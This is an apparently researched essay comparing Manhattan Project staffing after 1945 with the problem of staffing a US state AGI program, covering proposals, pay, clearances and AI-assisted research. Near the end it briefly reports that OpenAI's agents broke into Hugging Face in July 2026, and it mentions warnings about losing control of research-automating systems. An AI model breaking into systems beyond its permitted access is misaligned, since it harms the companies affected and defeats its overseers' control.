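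Bradbury's position was that the laboratory would seek a draft deferment only for a man essential to its program and would release anyone else. He admitted that this was unfair to the man concerned but said war was "by nature unfair". The draft therefore still kept some young men at Los Alamos after their professors had left.

In May 1946 the draft was extended to men aged 26 to 29, except fathers and veterans. The District then required contractors to get its clearance before rehiring former project workers who had become liable, because it did not want men who had left when the rules were loose to come back for protection. In August the government tightened the rules again, allowing support only for men who were "irreplaceable and indispensable", and the District rejected cases that did not clearly qualify.

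After wartime job controls ended, atomic laboratories poached staff from one another, and draft rules did nothing to stop it. Los Alamos complained that its competitors did not seem to feel bound by pay controls. From June 1946 the Loomis committee's salary ceiling limited the bidding, but Los Alamos still had to compete with laboratories closer to cities.

### The campaign for civilian control

The scientists who opposed Army control had started to organize before Bradbury took over. On 30 August 1945 some of them founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, and similar groups formed at Chicago and Oak Ridge. In October Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It proposed a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its security rules.

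Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill because they thought delay would be worse, and many younger scientists felt betrayed. Szilard, who had petitioned Truman over the use of the bomb, lobbied against it. Condon became the scientific adviser to a Senate committee under Brien McMahon that prepared a rival bill. The local groups formed a national federation, and William Higinbotham, who had led the electronics group at Los Alamos, went to Washington to run its office.

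The scientists won most of what they wanted. Truman signed McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. It put five full-time civilian commissioners in control, advised by a military committee. But it also tightly restricted information and allowed the death penalty for revealing secrets with intent to harm the United States, a harsher penalty than any in the bill the scientists had defeated.

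The campaign also prolonged the uncertainty that was driving people away from Los Alamos. Bradbury had warned in October 1945 that the longer the legislation took, the fewer good people would remain, and Groves complained in January that "certain forces" were holding it up. If Congress had passed the War Department's bill that autumn, the staff would have known the laboratory's future much sooner, though some of them would have refused to work under the new law.

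*Los Alamos* calls the Act the biggest boost to the laboratory's confidence that year. It became law a month before free travel home ended, so people who had waited until the last moment knew that civilians would be in charge. The effects of the deadline and the law therefore cannot be separated.

### The new Commission and the old contract

The commissioners visited Los Alamos in November 1946, and Bradbury gave them a letter on its future. He wanted the laboratory to concentrate on the nuclear parts of bombs and leave the rest of the engineering to Sandia and the armed forces, because he feared that responsibility for complete weapons would stifle long-range research. According to Y-12, he also wanted to move routine production elsewhere so that an accident at Los Alamos would do less damage to the country. The Commission took over on 1 January 1947.

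The University of California also stayed, though Sproul wanted to be rid of weapons work. He had practical reasons to leave as well. The first audit of the laboratory's property, in May 1946, found that the accounts were not fit to be audited, and a team was still counting equipment at the end of the year.

But the University could not easily leave. It employed the staff, and the laboratory could have lost more of them if their employer had changed while so many were deciding whether to stay. The government also paid for Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, so Sproul would have had to refuse an agency whose money he needed. These reasons are partly inference, but they fit what followed. Pelfrey describes wartime service that became "a more or less permanent marriage". The Commission and its successors kept renewing the 1943 contract, and the University ran Los Alamos without a competitor for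 almost sixty years.

The contract became easier to run once the University's role was no longer secret, because equipment orders could go straight to the office that handled them. An Army colonel, Lyle Seeman, also became associate director for administration while commanding the military post. Bradbury told the University that this smoothed the laboratory's dealings with the Army and gave the University additional protection.

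### The 1948 tests

In April and May 1948 the laboratory tested three new bomb designs in Operation Sandstone at Enewetak, another atoll in the Marshall Islands. The largest explosion was equal to about 49,000 tons of TNT, more than twice the Nagasaki bomb. The designs used scarce bomb material more efficiently, which let the United States build up its stockpile faster.

The tests are better evidence of the laboratory's recovery than staff totals, because comparable counts for 1947 and 1948 are hard to find. Froman directed the scientific work, with Alvin Graves as his deputy. Both had come from Chicago in 1943, and Graves had survived the accident that killed Slotin. Los Alamos had rebuilt itself around people like them, who had ranked a level or two below its famous scientists during the war.

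In 1948 Los Alamos had enough people to improve fission bombs, but too few to develop a hydrogen bomb as well. Bradbury and the Commission's scientific advisers expected a hydrogen bomb to need at least as much work as the wartime bombs had.

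## Who would staff a state AGI program today

The people who build the most capable AI systems mostly work for private companies, and the United States government has no comparable team. Several writers and one congressional commission have proposed that the government direct a program to build AGI, but they have written more about security and money than about why a researcher would join.

### What the proposals assume

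The best-known proposal is *Situational Awareness* by Aschenbrenner (2024), a researcher whom OpenAI fired that year. He predicted that the government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of "a few hundred researchers" to move to a secure site. These researchers would not necessarily become government employees. He compared the arrangement to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture among the government, the AI companies and the cloud companies that own the computers.

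The researchers would accept "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave", and would work in a SCIF, a sealed and guarded facility for handling secrets. Aschenbrenner did not explain what would stop a contractor's employee from resigning. He expected a sense of duty to bring people in. He thought life at the site would be tolerable because San Francisco's AI researchers already live as if in a small college town. He also expected AI systems to take over much of the research soon afterward, so the team would not have to stay as long.

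Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast. Dubach checked it in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not started such a project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defense. Some of the forecast's deadlines have not passed yet.

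The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which puts orders for it ahead of others in a supplier's queue.

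Neither measure recruits anyone. Researchers would presumably stay on their companies' payrolls, and the companies would have to retain them. Tong and Martina (2024), in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported that the commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. The commission did recommend money for more in-house experts and a fellowship program to attract talent at the Commerce Department's export control office, where the staff would be federal employees.

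Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They reported that most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run a superintelligence project day to day. They suggested that the Energy Department supervise a partnership in which companies would supply the technical expertise and investors would receive profits from any model the project could safely sell.

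Harris and Harris gave more thought to keeping spies out than to recruiting researchers. They wanted investigators to check where researchers' families lived and where the researchers had traveled, and to monitor their communications after hiring. Staff might have to hand over personal phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris admitted that these measures slow research and frustrate researchers. They also proposed an executive order that would let companies hire and fire people based on background checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits.

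In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered a project under direct government control, without taking a position on whether it should exist. She noted that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act might let the government control the supply of computing power and compel companies to accept contracts. This could amount to a ban on training frontier models anywhere else in the country, although she noted that lawyers dispute how far the powers reach. If it did, researchers who wanted to train frontier models in the United States would have to join the project, but they could still choose other work or another country.

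Most of her recommendations about staff concern what they could do after joining. She proposed a separate team for each approach to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause and raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret. The law would also protect whistleblowers. These provisions might help recruitment, because some researchers would be more willing to join a secret project if they could challenge its leaders.

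### What exists in October 2026

The government has started several AI initiatives, but none gathers frontier researchers into a state program. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI-assisted research. The goal is to speed up science, and the order does not require the department to build AGI or hire the people who could.

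A smaller program brings the companies closer to defense work. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a partnership between the Defense Department's research agency, the National Science Foundation and the government's AI standards center. It will give university teams access to large amounts of computing power and advanced models to study how to understand and control AI systems and protect them from attack. Eight frontier AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies attended its planning workshop in January 2026. The organizers want people to move between universities, companies and government, but universities lead the research teams.

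On 29 September 2026 executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, they agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. Signing was voluntary, and the accord seems to have no legal force. The companies remain in control of development.

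Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not operate as a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. El Cronista found no timeline in Trump's announcement, so the deadline may come from elsewhere. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists among the members Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor would be useful if the government wanted to change its hiring rules for AI experts, but nobody has announced that the task force will do so.

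### How many people, and where they work

There is no agreed count of frontier AI researchers because it depends on who is included. Aschenbrenner's figure of a few hundred covers the core team of a merged project. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study by the Institute for Law & AI, estimates that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security alone. The total must be larger, since it also includes the people who design and train the models and build the software and computer systems they run on.

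The Institute studied how the government could quickly bring in experts during an AI emergency. Staffing a permanent program is a different task, but the Institute's survey of where experts work applies to both. Most work at companies, universities and nonprofit groups, or at research centers, such as RAND, that the government funds but does not run. The government has some experts at its AI standards center, DARPA and the national laboratories, but their teams are small and overstretched.

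Estimates of how many people would have to live or work under strict security also differ. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models from theft, told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that most laboratory work does not require direct access to a frontier model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Nevo thinks only small groups working directly on the most sensitive parts would need the strictest isolation.

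Harris and Harris would restrict more people because they worry about ideas as well as weights. Researchers told them that one expert could explain some training methods to another in ten minutes, and that these methods could make training ten times more efficient. A guarded room for the weights would not stop such a conversation, so Harris and Harris wanted everyone on the project to have a clearance. If they are right, many more researchers would have to agree to restrictions than under Nevo's approach.

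### Pay and company shares

Government salaries are far below what companies pay the most sought-after researchers. The standard federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was describing a rival's offers to a few people, so the figure is weak evidence of what ordinary researchers earn. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that keeping hundreds of specialists on the government payroll at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that existing pay limits would probably rule it out.

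Many AI experts hold stock options or other interests in their employers, and federal conflict-of-interest rules could require them to sell before taking a government post. A researcher who expects the company's value to rise could lose more by selling than by taking a lower salary. The Institute also warns that restrictions on former government employees could limit their later work.

The Institute examined several ways of bringing in outside experts and thought these three the most promising.

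| Route into government | Advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the home employer can share the cost | Excludes staff of for-profit companies |
| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Open to company staff | The person may not do work that regular employees already do |
| "Schedule A" appointment | Allows a wider range of work | The home employer cannot share the cost |

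Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. The Institute also found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates, and that companies may refuse to lend people in a crisis, when the companies themselves need them most.

Contracts with companies avoid some of these difficulties, which helps explain why three of the four proposals favor or allow them. Employees could keep their salaries and shares while their company worked for the government. The plan to let investors profit from the project's models would also help preserve the value of those shares. But the employees would still need clearances to see secret work.

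### Foreign researchers and clearances

A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. The two did not name the researcher or give a count, so the figure is only a rough guide. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. Its chart, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers roughly the top 20 percent of researchers worldwide and sorts them by the country where they took their first degree. Many of them work in China, so the share in American companies could be quite different.

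Foreign researchers need permission to work in the United States, even on projects that aren't secret. Many hold employer-sponsored visas such as the H-1B, and a new employer has to file its own petition. Moving these researchers to a new state laboratory would therefore involve more immigration paperwork than contracting with their current company.

Ordinary security clearances are available only to citizens. According to the Institute, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take six months to more than a year. Past drug use can disqualify people or discourage them from applying, which the Institute thinks would matter especially in Silicon Valley.

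Noncitizens can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization, which lets them see specific classified information but nothing marked Top Secret. Harris and Harris want to expand this program aggressively because they think a national project would need foreign talent. They also want a faster clearance process that uses more data, since current checks can miss even a criminal record in another county.

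They do not think citizenship would settle the matter. They report that Chinese intelligence pressures people with relatives or property in China, including some American citizens of Chinese origin. Screening people by ancestry would treat many loyal researchers as suspects, and the two acknowledge that the Constitution would limit such measures. They also admit that the project would lose some of its most capable people under stricter screening. They say executive powers could help deal with researchers who failed the checks, but the published version of their study leaves out the details.

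China may already restrict some of its AI researchers. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, made some employees hand in their passports because they knew possible state secrets. Local governments reportedly called headhunters who tried to recruit its staff and told them to stop.

### What researchers say they want

Much of the evidence on whether researchers would join comes from people arguing for or against a state program. Aschenbrenner wrote that the idea surprised most of his friends in San Francisco, but most found it obvious once they had considered it. Their agreement that the government would step in does not show that they would move to a secure site themselves.

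Some researchers have asked for government control. One took Jeremie Harris aside during a laboratory visit and urged him to recommend nationalizing frontier AI research. Others told him the same, mostly because they thought their companies were neglecting security. But Harris and Harris also found that the culture at most AI laboratories was deeply averse to anything beyond token security measures. Researchers who want better protection against theft may still refuse to let investigators read their messages.

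Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, doubted that top engineers would accept a remote site. He told AI Frontiers that if the government told them to live in rural North Dakota, they would "go work at a startup" instead. This is one policy analyst's prediction, and it assumes that startups could still do comparable work. A government that controlled the supply of computing power could prevent that.

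Military work has already divided AI company staff. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. The protest shows that employees can make a company give up defense work, but most of Google's staff did not sign. Opinions may have changed since, now that frontier companies openly help defense agencies set research priorities.

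In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signers who want AI development to slow down would have reason to refuse to join a program like the one the commission recommended, whose stated purpose is to race to AGI. Some might join a state program with the power to pause, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, especially if it could also stop their former employers from racing ahead.

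## Which wartime methods a state AGI program could use

AI researchers disagree about whether anyone should race to build AGI, so a state program could not count on a shared motive as strong as the fear of a German bomb. It would depend more on the practical methods that Groves, Conant and Oppenheimer used. Most of those methods worked because of wartime conditions, and the table gives a rough judgment of how well each would work now.

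| Wartime method | What made it work | Prospects today |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts through a trusted employer | Scientists trusted universities, which had no product to sell | Good, through the AI companies |
| Matched pay | Academic pay was low, and wage controls limited rival offers | Good through a company, poor on the federal payroll |
| Releases from rival employers | The government was paying for much of the rivals' work | Poor, unless the rivals are partners |
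| Civilian status | Groves needed people who would not work under military rule | Good |
| Clearing foreigners | Groves could overrule security officers | Limited under present rules |
| The draft and limits on quitting | Congress and the President had wartime powers | None without new laws |
| An isolated site | Scientists accepted hardship in wartime | Poor for a whole staff, fair for small groups |
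| Free discussion inside a fence | One laboratory employed the people who needed to talk | Good within one company, hard among several |

### Contracts with companies

The university contract is the easiest method to copy. Seidel says it helped recruiting because scientists were more comfortable with a university as their patron than with the military or industry. Most frontier researchers already work for a company, so if the state contracted with that company, they would not have to change employers.

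Ordinary federal procurement would be slow, since choosing a supplier can take up to two years, according to the Institute for Law & AI. But the Defense and Energy Departments can sign "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual rules. The government used these to develop vaccines and treatments for COVID-19. Such agreements are meant for research and prototypes, which fits a program to build AGI, though negotiating every term from scratch can take longer than awarding an ordinary contract.

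A state AGI program that used contractors would still need government experts. A contractor may advise officials but may not make the government's decisions, and the agency must have staff who can judge the contractor's work. Groves had Conant and Tolman to advise him. A state AGI program would need people of similar standing, and conflict-of-interest rules would make them hard to recruit from the companies they would supervise.

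A company would also want different things from a contract than the University of California did. The University wanted to get out of weapons work. In March 1944 Robert Underhill, who negotiated its contracts, told Oppenheimer to plan for "tapering off", and later gave notice that the contract would end in June 1947. Seidel argues that the University stayed partly because Lawrence wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to pay for a new accelerator, and had asked for $9.6 million. An AI company would be more likely to want to keep what it had built and sell it, so the contract would have to settle who owned the models.

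### A physicist's pay and a researcher's

Under the "no loss, no gain" rule at Los Alamos, a professor's yearly pay rose because he worked two more months. For comparison, suppose a frontier AI researcher receives $1 million a year, with $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in company shares. Actual pay varies a great deal, so these figures are only illustrative.

| Person | Pay before joining | Pay after joining | Change |
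|---|---|---|---|
| Professor joining Los Alamos in 1943 | $4,000 for ten months | $4,800 for twelve months | Up 20 percent |
| Researcher moving to the federal pay scale | $1,000,000 | About $200,000 | Down 80 percent |
| Researcher staying with a contractor | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | None |

Even someone earning $400,000 in total would lose half of that by moving to the federal scale. Having to sell shares could cost more than the pay cut. If the researcher on $1 million also had to sell $3 million in shares, and the company then doubled in value over two years, the researcher would miss a $3 million gain on top of losing $1.6 million in pay.

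The contractor's row leaves out a cost to the company, because federal rules limit how much of one employee's pay it can charge to a contract that repays its costs. If the limit is about $650,000, the company would have to cover the other $350,000 of a researcher's $1 million pay, or $105 million a year for 300 researchers. It might do so if it could sell the resulting models. Otherwise, the government would have to make exceptions, as the Manhattan District did for industrial managers.

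Matching company pay for hundreds of permanent specialists would probably be too expensive for an ordinary agency, but a program on the Manhattan Project's scale could afford it. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put that project's yearly cost at about 0.4 percent of the country's output, or $100 billion today. Paying 300 researchers $1 million each would take 0.3 percent of that sum, and $10 million each would take 3 percent. The bigger obstacle would probably be persuading Congress to let some federal employees earn many times what their superiors do.

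Money might not be enough to recruit leading AI experts. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls the workforce the biggest hurdle for publicly run AI and rejects the idea that hiring top experts is "just a matter of cutting a bigger check". During the war, wage controls kept rival laboratories from outbidding Los Alamos by much, but a company today could answer any government offer with a higher one. A large recruiting drive could therefore raise pay for all researchers, including those the government was paying for through contracts.

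### Releases, machines and the right to quit

Conant could ask other laboratories for physicists because OSRD paid for much of the laboratories' work and they were all contributing to the same war effort. An AI company has no such reason to release its best people, especially if they would help a competitor.

Companies also own most of what AI researchers need for their work. A physicist who came to Los Alamos could bring published knowledge and sometimes a borrowed accelerator. A researcher who left a frontier company would lose access to its computers, its models and its unpublished records of which training methods had failed.

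The government might be able to supply the computers, which would give researchers who care most about working on the largest models a reason to join. Berg and Ho's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project could speed up the growth of computing power for AI by two years. So far, though, companies have been offering computing to the government. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing to the Genesis Mission. Companies can lend machines in this way without giving up any staff.

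Civilian status would be easy to grant, since none of the main proposals would put researchers in uniform. But Groves could rely on civilians partly because the draft discouraged the younger ones from leaving. The average age of the scientific and technical staff at Los Alamos was under thirty, so most of the men were liable for the draft. The United States stopped drafting people in 1973. California, where several frontier companies have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements.

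A state program could pay bonuses to people who stayed until a fixed date, much as the District paid machinists' fares home after six months. It could also require people to keep its secrets after they left. Neither measure would stop someone who had decided to leave, and the people the program most needed would have the best offers elsewhere.

### Trusting people with the secrets

Groves cleared Oppenheimer, and kept other people he had doubts about, because he had the authority and thought he needed them. Formal clearance at Los Alamos was also slow, so from September 1943 the laboratory supplemented it where necessary by having members vouch for one another's loyalty. This was practical because many people in the field had worked together.

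Frontier AI is a fairly small field too. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, writes in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Researchers could therefore vouch for many of the people a program wanted, including foreigners. But British officials vouched for Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy. A similar mistake could do more damage today, because a spy who copied a model's weights would have the finished model, while Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only a description of a bomb that it still had to build.

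The program could reduce the risk of leaks by limiting what any one person could do. The National Security Agency began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets, AI Frontiers reports. If no one person could copy the model weights, officials might reasonably clear some people they would otherwise reject. A two-person rule would do little to protect training methods that a researcher could remember.

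An isolated town would probably drive away more people than it protected. Keeping the model weights in a guarded building in an existing technology center would impose much less on researchers' families, and most staff could work outside the building.

The free discussion that Los Alamos got in return for its isolation would be worth copying, because nobody can predict which researchers a result will help. A program that merged competing companies would have trouble arranging such discussion, since the companies would be reluctant to show each other their methods. If the government instead gave each company a separate contract, it would recreate the barrier between Chicago and Los Alamos, and the companies might repeat one another's mistakes.

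### No war, no finish line and less to hide

Pearl Harbor gave Americans an enemy and a reason to accept orders, restricted sites and lower pay. The United States and China compete over AI but are not at war. Some researchers want their country to win that competition, while others think the competition itself is the danger. According to Townhall, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories have signed a letter asking the industry to pace frontier development.

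The bomb project also had a definite end. Scientists could take leave from a university because they expected to return when the war was over, and most of the leaders did so within months. AGI has no test as clear as the explosion in New Mexico. Laye's column describes how hard the term is to define, and some analysts prefer a narrower milestone, a system that could do ten years of AI research in one year. The work would continue after any such milestone, because the government would have to run the system, protect it and keep ahead of rivals. Researchers asked to accept constant monitoring would want to know how long it would last, and the program might not be able to tell them.

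The government could not hide a state AGI program. Its data centers would need vast amounts of electricity, and competitors would notice if hundreds of well-known researchers changed jobs. Much of the science is already public. Chessen and Martell argue that knowledge of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has spread irreversibly since 2017 and that trying to restrict it would mostly slow the United States. Once a model is in use, a rival can also copy some of its abilities by training a smaller model to imitate its answers.

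During the Manhattan Project, tens of thousands of people knew that Oak Ridge existed but not what it made. A state AGI program could similarly work in the open while protecting its weights and newest methods. But officials would need to justify each restriction on staff by naming the secret it protects, because every restriction would drive away recruits.

### Absorbing companies, or waiting for a crisis

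Supporters of a state program can answer that the government could contract with whole companies instead of recruiting people one at a time, which would bring in each company's staff, computers and records together. This seems the strongest reply, although the government would then depend on the companies' managers to keep their staff, much as it depended on DuPont at Hanford.

Nationalization would go further. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction such as AI cannot be left to oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the opposite case and describes calls for nationalization as a recurring response to new technologies. The difficulty for staffing is that a government can take over a company's property but not its employees. It would presumably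 also have to buy out the employees' shares, which would remove one of their main reasons to stay and give many of them enough money to leave.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts as plausible that AGI is coming and will be essential to military competition, but argues that a government takeover need not follow.

A crisis could quickly change researchers' minds about joining a government program. Most American physicists moved into military work as the country entered the war. If China stole a leading model or used one in an attack, researchers who now dislike the idea of a government program might volunteer. But an accident caused by AI could draw researchers to a program devoted to controlling AI systems and away from one devoted to racing. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company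 that hosts AI models, many laboratory employees asked the industry to slow down.

The government might also need only a few of the best people. Oppenheimer got fewer than half of the physicists he first tried to recruit, and Los Alamos still succeeded. If a core team of a few hundred is enough, a state program could fail to persuade most researchers and still build AGI. But a small team would depend more on particular people, whose decisions to join or refuse might sway their friends. Bethe and Bacher were worth a concession from Groves both for their own work and for their influence on other scientists.

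### Apollo and the vaccine program as models

Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, a former chief AI officer of the Defense Department, think the Apollo program is a better model than the Manhattan Project. Apollo cost a similar share of national output but was public and civilian, and it produced technology with civilian and military uses. They want an AGI program to fund alternatives to today's leading AI methods, safety research, new energy supplies and wider use of AI across the economy. They fear that a secret military project would provoke an arms race with China and make the public distrust AI.

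An open, Apollo-style program would ease some of the staffing problems. Openly published work does not require clearances, so universities and foreign researchers could take part more easily, and people could join without moving to a guarded site. Apollo also trained new people. Martell's mother, for example, earned a mathematics degree in 1962 with a related scholarship. But a student who started a degree now would finish too late for a program meant to succeed in two or three years. Openness would do little to protect a leading model's weights, so the program would still need a smaller secret part, which the government would also have to staff.

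Laye prefers Operation Warp Speed, the partnership the government used to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, as a model. Under his plan, officials would define the goal, coordinate computing power, protect the companies from spies and pay for a few ambitious projects. The companies would do most of the research. He cites a workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts were skeptical of direct government management because AI talent was dispersed and private companies led the field.

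Laye remarked that the leading teams came from two laboratories, which suggests that the talent is less dispersed than the workshop thought. If so, the government could reach most of it through a few contracts, which supports his plan better than the workshop's reasoning does. He was also certain that good coordination would produce an automated AI researcher within a year, but he gave no calculation for this.

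### AI systems that do research

All these plans assume that the program needs many human researchers. In 2026 the companies began to report that their own AI systems were doing part of the work. Anthropic wrote in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It used "leads" for work that Claude carried out under human supervision. OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an automated research intern able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

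The companies made these measurements themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. Independent evidence is less encouraging than the headline figures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results.

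At the reported figures, AI would not yet shrink a program's staff much. Suppose Anthropic's 26 percent measures human effort and Claude's share now takes no human time. People would still have to do the other 74 percent, so the same staff could do at most about 35 percent more work (1 divided by 0.74 is 1.35). If Claude's share were 90 percent, 30 people could do the work of 300. A 35 percent gain would make little difference to recruiting. Needing only 30 people would make it easier to pay, clear and house everyone, but losing any one of them would matter far more.

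Some people expect the share to rise soon. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was warning that people could lose control of such systems, which suggests that automation would also create work for humans. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends increasing oversight as AI speeds up research. She also wants internal auditors, a risk team separate from the people managing the risks, and a board of technical experts that could block the training of new models. All of these would need people who understood frontier systems well enough to question them.

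The government also does not own the AI models that do the research. A program that worked through the companies could use their models and need fewer people. One that competed with them would start without those models and need more researchers than the companies for the same work.
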